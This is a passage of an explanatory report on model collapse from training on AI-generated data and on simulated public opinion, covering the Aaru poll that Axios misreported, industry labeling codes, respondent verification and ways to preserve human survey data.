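Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made model collapse widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and so on. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued writing about architecture, but the fifth soon moved on to something translated into more than 100 languages. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

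The finding about the 10% received less attention than the collapse, but it proved important. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued that earlier experiments were unrealistic because they discarded the old data each round, whereas text on the internet accumulates. They trained series of small language models on short children's stories. Errors grew when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed the same or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data, including the original stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those original stories, so the experiment tested the effect of keeping the original data, not of keeping human-written data.

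They also proved the result for a simple statistical model. If synthetic data replace the old data, the error after n rounds is n times the error of the first model. If the data accumulate, it is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first model's error, and this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. By the tenth round, the new batch is only a tenth of the data. Its random errors therefore shift the estimate by only a tenth as much, and add a hundredth as much to the squared error.

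Bounded error is better than collapse, but collecting more human data is better still. The table shows the squared error in estimating an average, with the first model's error set to 1 and all batches the same size.

| Rounds | Synthetic data replace the old data | Synthetic data added to the old data | New human data added to the old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
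| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Whether the third column counts as model collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in the research, some of which conflict. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that keeps growing, so by their definition accumulation avoids it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, an error 15 times as large after ten rounds looks like collapse.

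Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions depend on conditions unlike those in real AI development. Two of them also worked on the accumulation study, so their conclusion isn't independent, but they do take the loss of rare data seriously. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had seen signs of this loss in an experiment with pictures of faces. Accumulation preserved major differences such as gender, but the models seemed to stop generating details like glasses. A simulated public could likewise keep its Democrats and Republicans but lose people with unusual combinations of views.

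### Mixed data

The real web contains old human text, new human text and AI text, often without labels. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that in such mixtures, as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. This happens when the synthetic data are systematically wrong, because more data can't remove that kind of error.

How much this matters depends on the size of the bias in the average. Suppose a model overstates support for a policy by 20 points. If it supplies 0.1% of the answers, the average will be wrong by 0.02 points no matter how many answers there are, which is still more accurate than any pollster could be. If it supplies 24%, the error is 4.8 points. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) shows that training in two stages, instead of on a mixture, can avoid the problem in a simple statistical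 model. But a developer can't separate the data into stages without knowing which are synthetic.

In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, a Google study from January, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) assume that nobody can tell synthetic data from real data. In each round, a fixed share of the new data comes from the latest model and the rest from the real world. If a developer averages all the data, the squared error keeps falling. When no more than half of the new data are synthetic, the error falls about as fast as with purely human data, and doubling the number of rounds roughly halves it. With 90% synthetic data, halving the error eventually takes about 32 times as many rounds.

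A classifier trained partly on its own labels can stay wrong permanently. Suppose the first dataset contains no example of a rare case, and the model guesses its label incorrectly. The model then keeps adding wrong labels for that case, while real data adds correct ones. If more than half of the new labels come from the model, the correct ones may never catch up. In the random process behind the proof, the chance of this is 20% when 60% of the labels are synthetic, and 80% when 90% are.

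Amin and colleagues also found methods that keep learning no matter how much of the data is synthetic, as long as some true labels keep arriving. One method looks for labels that differ from the previous model's predictions. These labels must have come from the real world, so the developer can learn from them even though the origin of most of the data is unknown. But the method requires access to the previous model, a known rate of contamination and a single correct label for each case. Opinions don't meet the last condition. A post that differs from the model's usual output could have come from a person or from the same model simulating someone else.

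The 24% of web pages with AI text is not directly comparable to the 50% threshold in these proofs, because many different models wrote that text, some of the pages also contain human text, and developers filter the pages they train on. But the figure includes pages from before ChatGPT, so the share among newly written pages is probably higher.

### Why old human text is not enough

*From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) proves that without fresh real data, later models can't improve on the best estimate available from the original data, even if developers keep all of it. Synthetic data generated from the original dataset add no information about the world to it.

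A modest amount of new human data greatly reduces the error. In the simplest case, developers train each new model on a new sample of the same size. With samples of 100 and no human data after the first round, the squared error eventually reaches 100 times the first model's. If 10% of each new sample is human, it levels off at about five times the first model's, and if half is human, at about 1.3 times. If the samples also keep growing, the error approaches zero.

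These results, like the other proofs here, assume that the truth stays the same. That is nearly right for a language's grammar over a few years. Public opinion can change faster, and surveys from before the change can't reveal it.

If support for the policy in the earlier example rises from 50% in the original human data to 56% and stays there, a model that still reports 50% is off by six points. In this example, 10% of the new data in each later round come from people and the rest come from the latest model. If each batch replaces the last, the error shrinks by a tenth every round and falls to 2.1 points after ten rounds. If developers instead add equal-sized batches to all their existing data, the error is still 4.9 points after ten rounds. With no new human data, the error stays at six points under either approach.

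In this example, accumulation protects against collapse but makes the model slower to reflect changes in people's opinions. The example overstates this delay if the model can distinguish old text from new by its date, or if developers give recent human data more weight. Both still require somebody to collect recent human data.

### When synthetic data help

Synthetic data can also improve models. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes several studies where it did, including one where incorrect synthetic solutions helped a model learn to reason because the researchers knew which ones were wrong. In mathematics or programming, a developer can generate a thousand solutions, check them automatically, and train on those that pass. The check adds information that the model's output lacked.

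According to *SynthSentry*, in all these successes developers control the training process, know which model generated the data, or have labels showing what is correct. They have none of these advantages with a large collection of unlabeled web text. To check a simulated opinion, they would need an answer from a person.

A developer could have another model judge whether a simulated opinion sounds realistic, but in the HumanLM study, AI-written responses were the most predictable to other models. A filter based on predictability would tend to keep those responses and discard the ones from people who mocked the question. Ziems and colleagues describe similar filters already used on some web text. These remove documents that a small model predicts poorly, often using Wikipedia as the standard, and tend to exclude minority dialects. Filtering can therefore leave a model better at mathematics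 but less representative of the public.

### What do AI laboratories buy?

AI laboratories buy human data from companies such as Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write and grade answers. This is a reason to doubt that AI will eliminate the demand for human judgment, but the demand is mostly for expertise. A doctor's correction to a diagnosis is good evidence of how a doctor would judge the case, but no evidence of whether patients would trust the diagnosis or follow the advice. The buyer also usually keeps the correction private.

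Preference ratings are closer to evidence about ordinary people, and some are public. Meta recruited 15,000 people in five countries through the pollster YouGov for its Community Alignment Dataset. PRISM, an Oxford project, recruited Prolific workers from 33 underrepresented countries. Projects that rely on volunteers can also reach many people, but not a typical group. OpenAssistant, an open project, had more than 13,000 contributors, but 89% of its annotators identified as male, and the annotators' median age was 26.

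Such datasets can show what certain people want from a chatbot, but are much less useful as evidence of what the public thinks, even when the conversations are about politics. Raters usually choose between two answers that models have written, so if neither expresses their view, the rating can't record it. A multiple-choice survey has a similar weakness, but its designers can ask people open questions first and base the options on their answers.

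Shumailov and colleagues predicted that records of people's genuine interactions with AI systems would become more valuable as AI text spread. Companies with popular assistants already have many such records, including some from people who would never join a survey panel. But the records show what people ask a chatbot, not what a representative sample of the public believes. Users also have good reasons to want them kept private. Like a simulation seller's private survey panel, the records may help a company correct its own model but give outsiders no way to check it.

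## What changes when campaigns, companies and the press use simulated opinion?

Readers can mistake simulated opinion for a poll when organizations publish it, and campaigns that use it privately can act on voters' supposed views without asking any voters. There is clear evidence that readers have mistaken simulated results for polls, but much less that simulated figures have changed public opinion or misled campaigns.

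### The Axios story

On March 19, 2026, Heartland Forward, a nonprofit in Bentonville, Arkansas, launched a campaign to halve US maternal deaths within five years. It had commissioned research from Aaru, the New York start-up that simulates populations with AI agents. Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) presents the results as the views of "Americans" and "respondents", 88% of whom consider maternal mortality a serious problem. It discloses only in a box at the end that Aaru simulated thousands of individuals. In its press release, Heartland Forward (2026) claimed a "clear national mandate" and described Aaru's method as "simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults", which could easily lead a reader to conclude that Aaru had surveyed real people.

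The news site Axios covered the launch the same day in *Olivia Walton* (2026), which reported new findings by Aaru that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. The original version didn't mention that the findings came from a simulation. Axios later described Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm" and added an editor's note about the change. The note is undated, but Tangermann's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say* places it in March. In April, Weatherby and Recht's New York Times guest essay, *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, brought the story to a much wider audience.

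The correction left another mistake in place. Aaru's figures, 52.6% for physicians and 52.1% for nurses, describe whom people trust as messengers on maternal health, not whether people trust their own doctors. Both majorities are also so slim that a three-point error would turn either into a minority, and Verasight's best simulation had an average error of 6.6 points. Aaru's method may be more accurate than Verasight's, but Heartland Forward gives no test results to support its claim that Aaru's data are "exceptionally accurate".

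What Axios reported may still be true. *Trustworthy Care from Conception to Cradle* (Peoples, Mendez and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which the vast majority of US adults who had ever given birth said they had trusted their health care team during pregnancy and afterwards. Axios could have cited that survey of real people instead.

Some of the other simulated findings are harder to defend. According to Heartland Forward, nearly 60% of respondents "report" that they or someone close to them has had complications in pregnancy or childbirth. Simulated people have no such experiences to report, so the model can only estimate how common they are. Aaru also estimated how many people know that the US has a higher maternal death rate than similar countries, but Verasight's strongest simulation did worst at predicting awareness of a news event.

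Twelve days after the first story, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) repeated the 88% as a finding about Americans. It attributed the figure to the nonprofit and didn't mention Aaru or simulation. The same article discussed whether Arkansas should extend Medicaid coverage for new mothers, so the simulated figure appeared in coverage of a real policy dispute.

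The campaign later paid for a survey of people. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that 77% of 1,001 registered voters said in July that maternal health in America needs to improve. That result doesn't confirm or refute the simulated 88%, because the question was different.

### Mixing people and AI agents

The Public Sentiment Institute's poll, also from March 2026, was more open about its method. The institute disclosed in its methodology statement, which FiftyPlusOne reproduced, that the sample combined 373 people with 114 AI agents. But disclosing the agents doesn't make them informative. If the 373 people were a random sample, the usual formula would give a margin of error of 5.1 percentage points. Counting the agents as respondents lowers it to 4.4, even though no more people have answered. If the agents were 10 points too favorable to a candidate, the combined result would be 2.3 points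 too favorable. Prediction-powered inference would instead use the 373 people's answers to correct the agents' errors.

Ipsos' *Marginal Moments* labels its results more clearly. During the 2024 British general election, Ipsos had AI personas react to candidates' statements and news of the debates. It reported that four out of five "AI personas" came to prefer a candidate from a party they hadn't preferred before, and warned that personas can't fully replicate human decisions. Because the finding itself includes the words "AI personas", a journalist would have to remove them to repeat Axios's mistake.

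### Can a simulated figure change real opinions?

Weatherby and Recht warn that simulated polls can influence the public opinion they are meant to report. People who read that most Americans support a policy may become more favorable to it, perhaps because they assume the majority has good reasons or want to be on the winning side. Political scientists call this a bandwagon effect. Experiments with ordinary poll results have found this effect in some settings but not others, and some people move toward the less popular side instead.

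In many of these experiments, researchers invented the percentages they showed participants. A figure can therefore affect people who believe it, even if it isn't true. This is indirect evidence that an unlabeled simulated figure could have the same effect as a real poll, since readers wouldn't know it was simulated. It isn't evidence of how people react when they know a figure is simulated.

The Axios case can't answer that question because it includes no measurements of readers' views before and after they saw the story. The July survey suggests that opinions on this subject are easy to change. After voters heard facts about maternal deaths, the share who said maternal health needs to improve rose from 77% to 86%, and by 21 points among Republican women. But the voters heard about deaths, not about other people's opinions, and the change may not have lasted beyond the interview.

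Even if a simulated figure changes minds, its effect on public opinion as a whole could be too small to notice. Suppose half the public supports a policy, a fifth of the public sees a simulated figure that overstates that support, and 5% of the opponents who see it switch sides. Support rises by half a point, which almost no survey could detect. Researchers could measure the effect directly with an experiment that randomly assigns people to see the figure labeled as a poll, see it labeled as a simulation, or not see it. They would then ask everyone for their own view and their guess about other people's views.

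The effect could be larger if it works through politicians and journalists. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, says she worries about elites asking AI what the public thinks and then repeating the answer to the public. Something like this may have happened in the first Axios story. Right after the simulated finding, Olivia Walton, who founded Heartland Forward's maternal health center, said that "a national effort would be less well received" than one led by states. But Heartland Forward may have chosen a state-led plan first and used the simulation to support it.

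Before the May 2026 elections in Britain, Full Fact found an AI-generated video on Facebook in which people who don't exist told an interviewer they would vote for Reform UK. A simulated poll could also mislead voters about a party's popularity, and nobody could expose it by looking for visual flaws.

### Learning only from people who respond

A campaign can also mislead itself if it adapts its message to predicted voters and then listens only to the people it contacts, because it may never find out what it got wrong about everyone else. Similarly, a company that decides not to launch a product may never find out if it was wrong about how customers would respond.

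Key reports that Aaru boasts that its technology is "used to select candidates for office". Prime Radiant is developing a tool for a British mayoral election that would suggest which topics canvassers should raise on each street. If the tool suggests parking, canvassers will ask about parking, and residents will probably have something to say. The canvassers' notes will then seem to confirm that parking was the right topic, even if most residents care more about rent.

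New answers from real people can make a campaign's overall estimate less accurate. Suppose a town has equal numbers of younger and older voters, and half of each group supports a housing plan. A simulation predicts support of 60% among younger voters and 20% among older ones, or 40% overall. The campaign decides it can't win over older voters and visits only younger ones. It finds 50% support among them and corrects its prediction for that group. Its estimate for the town falls to 35%, further from the true 50%, even though the answers it collected were accurate. The campaign could avoid this by also visiting some randomly chosen streets.

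Lenders have long had this problem, so its mechanism is well understood. They see whether approved applicants repay their loans but not whether rejected applicants would have. Key's reporting shows that companies are building tools to simulate opinion, but it does not show that any campaign has gone wrong in this way.

Campaigns also targeted voters long before they had language models. The difference now may be that a simulation supplies answers for the people nobody visited, which makes the gap in the evidence harder to see. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an article for the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, Allen Porter argues that absurd answers would do little harm and that answers that sound reasonable are the greater risk.

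### Is a predicted answer a way of being heard?

The democratic objection to simulated opinion would apply even if the predictions were perfect. FiftyPlusOne cites the political scientist Sidney Verba's view that polls give everyone an equal chance to take part in the democratic process. A poll of 1,000 reaches only about one American adult in 250,000, but the people it reaches can say something nobody expected, admit they don't know, or refuse to answer. Someone whose answer a model predicts can do none of these things, and usually won't know the prediction exists.

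G. Elliott Morris, the lead researcher on Verasight's simulation studies, compares simulated polling to a story by Isaac Asimov. In Morris's retelling, a computer called Multivac interviews one citizen, infers how everyone else would vote, and fills every elected office without an election. Multivac may well have been right about most people's votes, but those people had no say in who was elected.

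Current simulations also seem to misrepresent how people feel about politics. *Answering the persona, not the person* compares people's answers with those simulated by Gemini and GPT-5-mini. The simulated respondents were more interested in politics than real people, by 0.79 and 0.64 standard deviations. They were also more confident about taking part, and more inclined to think the political system gives people like them some influence. A party that relied on them would underestimate how many voters feel ignored. Real polls may have a milder version of the same bias, because people who agree to answer political surveys are probably more interested in politics than those who refuse.

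One reply is that polls already depend heavily on models. Morris (2026) writes that falling response rates have pushed nearly every pollster toward modeling. Pew, for instance, weights its panel by a dozen variables. Weighting weakens the idea that polls give everyone an equal voice, since a respondent with a large weight in effect speaks for people who weren't interviewed. But that respondent is still a real person giving their own opinion.

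Simulation may be least reliable for people who never answer polls, although the ability to include them is another argument in its defense. A simulation can include their demographic profiles, but its predictions for them come largely from people who did answer a survey or write something online. Some of those who refuse polls may also not want anyone to speak for them.

Some researchers have suggested that digital twins could give citizens more of a voice by acting as their personal delegates. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes these proposals but takes a different approach because of concerns about privacy, manipulation and people losing political skills. It uses language models to organize political parties' past decisions and statements, as an aid to reasoning rather than a substitute for representation. One advantage is that outsiders can compare the model's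 account of a party with the public record.

The strongest reply is that a speechwriter who privately tries 20 opening lines on a model isn't claiming to represent anyone, any more than one who imagines how an audience will react. Key suggests that ministers could test policies on synthetic audiences instead of leaking them to gauge the response, which often ends in an embarrassing U-turn. That would make government tidier, but a leak also gives real people a chance to object before the decision is final. If ministers dropped or kept policies on the basis of private simulations, the public would lose that chance without knowing it. James He, whose company Artificial Societies builds simulated audiences, told Key that he hopes policymakers will consult artificial societies, but that they should also talk to the people affected.

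### When parties can use simulated focus groups

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed rules for private use. The rules depend on why a political party wants a focus group (typically six to ten people who discuss a subject while researchers observe), how much harm a wrong result could do, and how closely the simulation is based on data about real voters.

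| What the party wants to do | What it can use |
|---|---|
| Understand how voters form and defend their views in discussion | Human focus groups at any level of risk; AI may help prepare questions and analyze the discussion |
| Compare messages for internal brainstorming | Any simulation, including characters invented by a language model |
| Make limited, reversible choices, such as how to allocate staff | Simulations based on real data, preferably corrected with human answers |
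| Choose paid advertising or target voters | Simulations corrected with human answers to decide what to test, then human groups or experiments before going ahead |

The first rule is the strictest because Novelli and colleagues think simulations can't reproduce how people influence each other. They cite one study in which simulated participants repeated themselves and soon ran out of new ideas, and another in which agents assigned to opposing political camps drifted toward the model's default views. Better models might overcome these faults, which would weaken the practical case for the rule but not the argument that voters should be heard.

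Novelli and colleagues illustrate the rules with an invented campaign with three messages. A simulation ranks message A first, B second and C last. In three focus groups, real swing voters respond most strongly to B, and their doubts about A differ from what the simulation predicted. The party chooses B, uses another simulation to see how opponents might attack it, and tests the revised version on people before buying advertisements.

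In this example, the human groups stop the party from choosing the wrong message. But no human group discusses C, so, as with the rejected shampoo ideas, the party won't find out whether the simulation was wrong about it. The rules are only a proposal, and Novelli and colleagues don't test whether parties that follow them make better decisions.

Parties may misuse simulations even when the technology works well. A faction within a party can rerun a simulation until it gets the result it wants, which Novelli and colleagues call "results shopping". If two messages are equally good and each simulation is equally likely to favor either, the faction has a 97% chance of getting its preferred result at least once in five independent runs. Novelli and colleagues recommend that one team commission the simulation and another interpret it, that someone inside the party have the power to request a human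 focus group, and that outsiders audit high-stakes uses.

Novelli and colleagues also worry that staff will lose the ability to interpret human focus groups if they rarely run them. A simulation takes hours instead of weeks, so a campaign under pressure will tend to choose it over a human group. Over several elections, the party could lose people who can tell polite agreement from enthusiasm. This is a prediction, but it draws on long-standing research about skills that fade after automation. They accept that a party that could never afford focus groups may gain more from simulation than it loses.

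They would forbid parties to present simulated results as public opinion, however good the simulation. They would also ban using simulations to design attacks aimed at another party's voters, discourage targeted groups from voting, or refine disinformation. They acknowledge that these bans aren't self-enforcing. Violations could also be hard to discover, because a simulated focus group has no participants outside the campaign who could tell a journalist what the party asked.

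## How can real human evidence be kept and recognized?

Professional bodies have already written rules for labeling simulated answers, and following them costs almost nothing. But labeling depends on researchers being honest, and it doesn't produce new human answers. Verifying respondents, paying for surveys and storing the results could do more but would usually cost much more.

### Labels and whom they bind

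The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters and survey researchers, amended its ethics code in June 2026. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) doesn't count AI-generated cases as research participants and requires researchers to identify any such cases in a study of public opinion. Under the code, researchers also shouldn't call AI-generated data a "poll", "survey" or similar term, because these words imply that the data come mainly from people.

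The rule about words may prevent more mistakes than the rule about disclosure. Heartland Forward disclosed Aaru's simulation in a box at the end of its "Maternal Health Poll", but Axios still reported the results without mentioning the simulation. An AAPOR member who published the same results today would need a different title. A journalist could still call them a poll, but could no longer copy that word from the title.

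The code is more lenient than FiftyPlusOne about samples that mix people and AI. The Public Sentiment Institute's sample was mainly human, with 373 people and 114 AI agents, so the institute could probably still call the result a poll under the code. It would have to tell readers clearly that the sample included AI agents, and report how many human answers it had.

An AAPOR task force with members from Gallup, Pew, Meta and the Census Bureau explained the reasons for such rules in a report released in May (AAPOR, 2026). *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) rates simulated answers as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys, but accepts them in clearly labeled pretests, pilots and exploratory work. It recommends reporting the number of human respondents and advises against reporting the number of AI ones, which reveals little about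 the quality of the data. A company following this advice would not advertise that it has 100,000 simulated voters.

Researchers can comply in a few sentences, partly because the rules require little. They must disclose whether and how anyone checked the AI's output, but the task force doesn't set a minimum standard for the check. The code also lets them answer "unknown" to some questions about AI, so a pollster who buys data from a secretive vendor may be able to comply without learning much about how the vendor produced it.

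Market researchers have an international code, published by their worldwide association ESOMAR and the International Chamber of Commerce. The code requires researchers to tell clients when they use synthetic data or personas, and how much human oversight there was (ICC/ESOMAR, 2025). When they publish findings, they must also tell the public if synthetic data played a significant role. The code doesn't define "significant" or forbid calling a simulation a survey. But clients can ask for independent checks of the data, which could reveal whether a supplier interviewed anyone.

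Daily Research News Online's *ISO Insight Standard Updated* (2026) reported on September 1 that ISO 20252, an international standard for research agencies, has a new edition. It requires agencies to have policies on AI and monitor its use, and its rules on sampling and panels are stricter, according to the Insights Association's *CIRQ Welcomes Newly Revised ISO 20252:2026 Standard*. The association has an interest in promoting the standard because its subsidiary audits agencies against it. Readers have to buy the text to know exactly what a certificate guarantees. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells it from €257.60.

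Pew's policy is the simplest. Deane (2026) writes in *How Pew Research Center is* that real people answer Pew's surveys and that Pew doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion. Its researchers may still use AI for tasks such as writing code or sorting people's written answers into categories.

| Rules | Who has to follow them | How they are enforced |
|---|---|---|
| AAPOR's code | AAPOR members, although AAPOR expects all opinion researchers to follow it | Formal investigations of alleged violations |
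| ICC/ESOMAR code | ESOMAR members and members of other associations that adopt it | Disciplinary investigations |
| ISO 20252 | Agencies that choose to seek certification, more than 400 so far | Outside audits |
| Pew's policy | Pew | Pew's own management |

On paper, the ICC/ESOMAR code also covers everyone involved in research, including clients, but ESOMAR has little power over a client who isn't a member. ESOMAR encourages researchers to write the code into their contracts, which helps only if the client hires a researcher who follows it. A start-up that belongs to no professional body can sell a simulation as a poll without facing any of these investigations or audits. News organizations could close much of this gap by refusing to report a "poll" that doesn't give the number of people interviewed.

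None of these rules will stop fraudsters, who have no reason to label their bots. Keeping bots out of human data requires checking the respondents.

### Checking that respondents are people

Recruiting people from randomly chosen addresses keeps out most mass fraud, but it is expensive, and an invited person can still use a chatbot to fill in the questionnaire.

An interviewer who visits the home can see who is answering. Home visits are usually the most expensive way to conduct a survey, and they require trust in the interviewers. Some interviewers have invented interviews to save themselves work, and language models make this easier. Survey firms can contact some respondents again to confirm that the interview took place, and AAPOR's code asks researchers to describe any such checks.

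A firm running an online survey could estimate how many of its respondents are fake by visiting or video-calling a small random sample of them. Suppose it checks 100 respondents and finds that all of them are real people who took the survey. The share of fakes is then probably below 3%, because if 3% were fake, the firm would find none only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). In practice, some respondents would refuse the check, and the firm couldn't tell whether they were fake or real people who valued their privacy.

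Opt-in panels can ask new members to photograph an identity document and then themselves. This makes it harder to open several accounts, but it gives a company sensitive records about people who only wanted to answer surveys. Under the ICC/ESOMAR code, researchers may collect only personal data that are relevant to their research. AAPOR members have to destroy identifying information as soon as they no longer need it. To follow these rules and still have evidence that its members are real, a panel can record when and how it checked each person and then delete the document.

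Personhood credentials would let people prove that they are human without giving their names. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues set out the idea in 2024. In a typical design:

1. A government office or another issuer checks that someone is a real person and hasn't already received a credential.
2. The person stores the credential on a phone.
3. When the person joins a survey panel, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is.
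4. The panel receives a code that is always the same for that person, so it can refuse a second account. Other panels receive different codes, so they can't combine their records.

The credential shows that a person opened the account, but not that the person answered the questions. A fraudster who earns $6,000 a month from each account, as in Kennedy's example, could pay other people $1,000 a month each to borrow their credentials and still make a large profit. On a panel like Pew's, where an account earns about $22 a month, borrowing a credential would hardly be worthwhile. Credentials would therefore work best on panels that also limit how often people can answer.

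Any identity check can also exclude people who have no documents or smartphone, or who don't trust whoever issues the credential. Suppose 10% of the public can't or won't pass a check, and 30% of that group support a policy, compared with 50% of everyone else. True support is then 48%. A survey without checks in which 5% of respondents are bots that always approve would show 50.6%, and a survey with perfect checks would show 50%. The checks would remove every bot but reduce the error only from 2.6 to 2.0 percentage points, because they would also remove real people. Weighting could correct some of the remaining error if the excluded people resembled others of the same age, income and region.

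This example assumes a fairly large difference in opinion and few bots. If a quarter of the respondents were bots, the checks would clearly be worth using. A panel could find out how much its checks matter by inviting some people who failed them to an in-person interview. The evidence that personhood credentials would improve surveys is still mostly theoretical.

### Does higher pay produce better answers?

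Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* that relying on pay alone can backfire, so higher pay may not be enough if fewer people want to answer surveys. In a classic experiment they describe, researchers promised a reward for drawing to some preschool children who already liked to draw. Once the rewards stopped, these children chose to draw less than children who had received no reward or an unexpected one. Raters also judged their drawings to be slightly worse.

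Rewarding people for a task can make them less interested in it, which psychologists call the overjustification effect. One explanation is that they start to think they are doing the task for the reward. Santy and colleagues believe something similar happens on crowdsourcing platforms. As workers lose interest, the platforms rely more on payments and controls, and the workers look for faster ways to finish, including chatbots. Dividing work into tiny tasks makes this worse because workers no longer see what the work is for.

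The experiment is weak evidence about surveys. The children enjoyed drawing, but few adults would fill in a product questionnaire for fun, so there is less enjoyment to lose. Much of the effect also appeared after the rewards stopped, and a survey panel can keep paying. Santy and colleagues cite several studies in which higher pay increased effort, but they don't report a new experiment.

Higher pay also attracts fraud. If an opt-in panel raises its payment from $1 to $2, a fraudster with five bot accounts earns twice as much too. A panel that invites people by post can raise its payments with much less risk, since outsiders can't join to collect the money. So it makes sense to control who can join before raising pay. Higher payments may still not persuade many people who refuse, as the UK's statistics office found with the Labour Force Survey.

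Santy and colleagues would rather make taking part enjoyable. They point to Wikipedia, whose editors work for free, and to the ESP Game, in which thousands of players labeled millions of images for fun. But they know of no data-collection game in machine learning that has lasted. Games also attract people who like games, so they could collect many real human answers without representing the public. That is a bigger problem for surveys of public opinion, such as views on taxes, than for labeling images.

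Survey organizations could borrow some of this without designing games. They could ask fewer repetitive questions, tell respondents what happened to the results, and pay for a completed set of tasks instead of each click. To test whether these changes help, a panel could, for example, randomly vary the payment and the length of the questionnaire, then compare how consistently people answer and how many return.

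### Public surveys and sealed results

Public funding would support the surveys that everyone uses but no single company wants to pay for. Associations of American political scientists and population researchers have defended this funding, and in Britain it restored most of the Labour Force Survey's sample, although most selected households still don't take part. The main risk is budget cuts, because nobody can go back and collect the data for a missed month or year.

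A public survey is most useful for checking simulations if it repeats some questions with the same wording and method. But each repeated question leaves less room for new ones, and published results can end up in models' training data, after which they are no longer a fair test.

One solution is to keep some results secret until simulators have made their predictions:

1. A survey organization that sells no simulations writes 30 new questions and puts them to a random sample of the public.
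2. When the interviews end, it publishes the wording, the population and the dates, but not the answers. It also publishes a digital fingerprint of the results file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.
3. Companies that sell simulations submit their predictions within a day or two.
4. The organization publishes the human results and everyone's scores. Anyone can check that the file matches the fingerprint.

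Verasight's Senate forecasts were an informal version of this test. A sealed survey would extend the test to subjects that nobody votes on. Sealing a survey that someone was already conducting would cause a short delay but add little to its cost.

The scores would need to be compared with the error expected from chance and with the score of the most similar old poll. Even perfect predictions of public opinion would miss the results of a 1,000-person survey by about 1.3 points on average when opinion is evenly divided, because of chance in who gets selected. The organization could enter the old poll's results as a prediction itself to see which simulators beat them.

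Companies could cheat by secretly interviewing a few hundred people while the results are sealed. An opt-in survey of 500 costs less than $2,500 at Verasight's prices, which is cheap for a good score. A short deadline would make this harder. A stricter test would require companies to hand over their software before the organization reveals the questions.

Companies that expect a poor score may not take part. Customers could respond by asking every seller for its record on sealed tests and treating the lack of one as a warning. A harder problem is that the human survey can be wrong too. If people with little interest in politics rarely respond, a simulation that represents them correctly would score worse than one that copies the survey's bias. Election results and administrative records don't have this weakness, so organizers should include questions whose answers can be checked against those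 sources.

### Archives and a right of access

Researchers need old human data to measure change and to test whether models can track it. An archive should record the exact wording of the questions, when people answered, and how the survey recruited them and kept out bots. AAPOR's disclosure rules already cover most of this. Its members also expect one another to share data on request, though they may hold a dataset back for up to a year after publishing findings. The main extra work would be keeping this information attached to the data, so that someone who merges files in 2040 can still tell which answers came from people.

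Collection dates help identify human answers because those from before 2020 almost certainly didn't come from a modern language model. An early date doesn't prove that a person gave an answer, since simpler bots and dishonest interviewers existed long before then. For newer data, an archive would need evidence of how researchers recruited participants and checked their identities. It could also publish digital fingerprints of its files so that nobody can add simulated answers later without being detected.

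Privacy limits what an archive can release. Twenty yes/no questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers, so a detailed record can point to one person even without a name. The data behind a digital twin, with hundreds of answers per person, are riskier. AAPOR now expects its members to consider, before they release data, how AI could be used to identify participants. An archive could keep the most detailed records on its own computers and let researchers submit analyses and receive only totals.

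John Burden, Maurice Chiodo and colleagues have argued for a legal right to access human data uncontaminated by AI, partly because companies that collected large amounts early could otherwise have a lasting advantage over newcomers. A law could require companies to share their data, or to let outsiders analyze it without taking a copy. Sharing would give more people the data but also create more chances for a leak.

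Anthropic has tried a voluntary form of the second option. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of how people use the chatbot. Anthropic collected the data and gave the groups only aggregate results, which they analyzed independently. The company acknowledges that data on how people really use AI are concentrated in a few laboratories. The pilot suggests that outside access is technically possible, but Anthropic chose to offer it and could stop. The researchers also had to rely on Anthropic to collect the data correctly. A legal right could address this by allowing an audit.

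A right of access could also make people less willing to provide data. Under the ICC/ESOMAR code, researchers can reuse personal data only in ways that fit the original purpose, and must respect people's requests not to have it used for anything else. Someone who agreed to help a university study loneliness didn't necessarily agree to help a company build a simulated customer. Santy and colleagues describe Stack Overflow users who changed or deleted their own posts to hinder AI training. If survey respondents reacted the same way, a right of access could reduce the supply of human evidence, so it would probably need to let people opt out.

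### AI interviewers

AI can also lower the cost of collecting human evidence by interviewing people instead of simulating their answers. An AI interviewer can talk to thousands of people at once, in many languages and at any hour. As in Park and colleagues' two-hour interviews, the answers are human ground truth if the respondents are real people.

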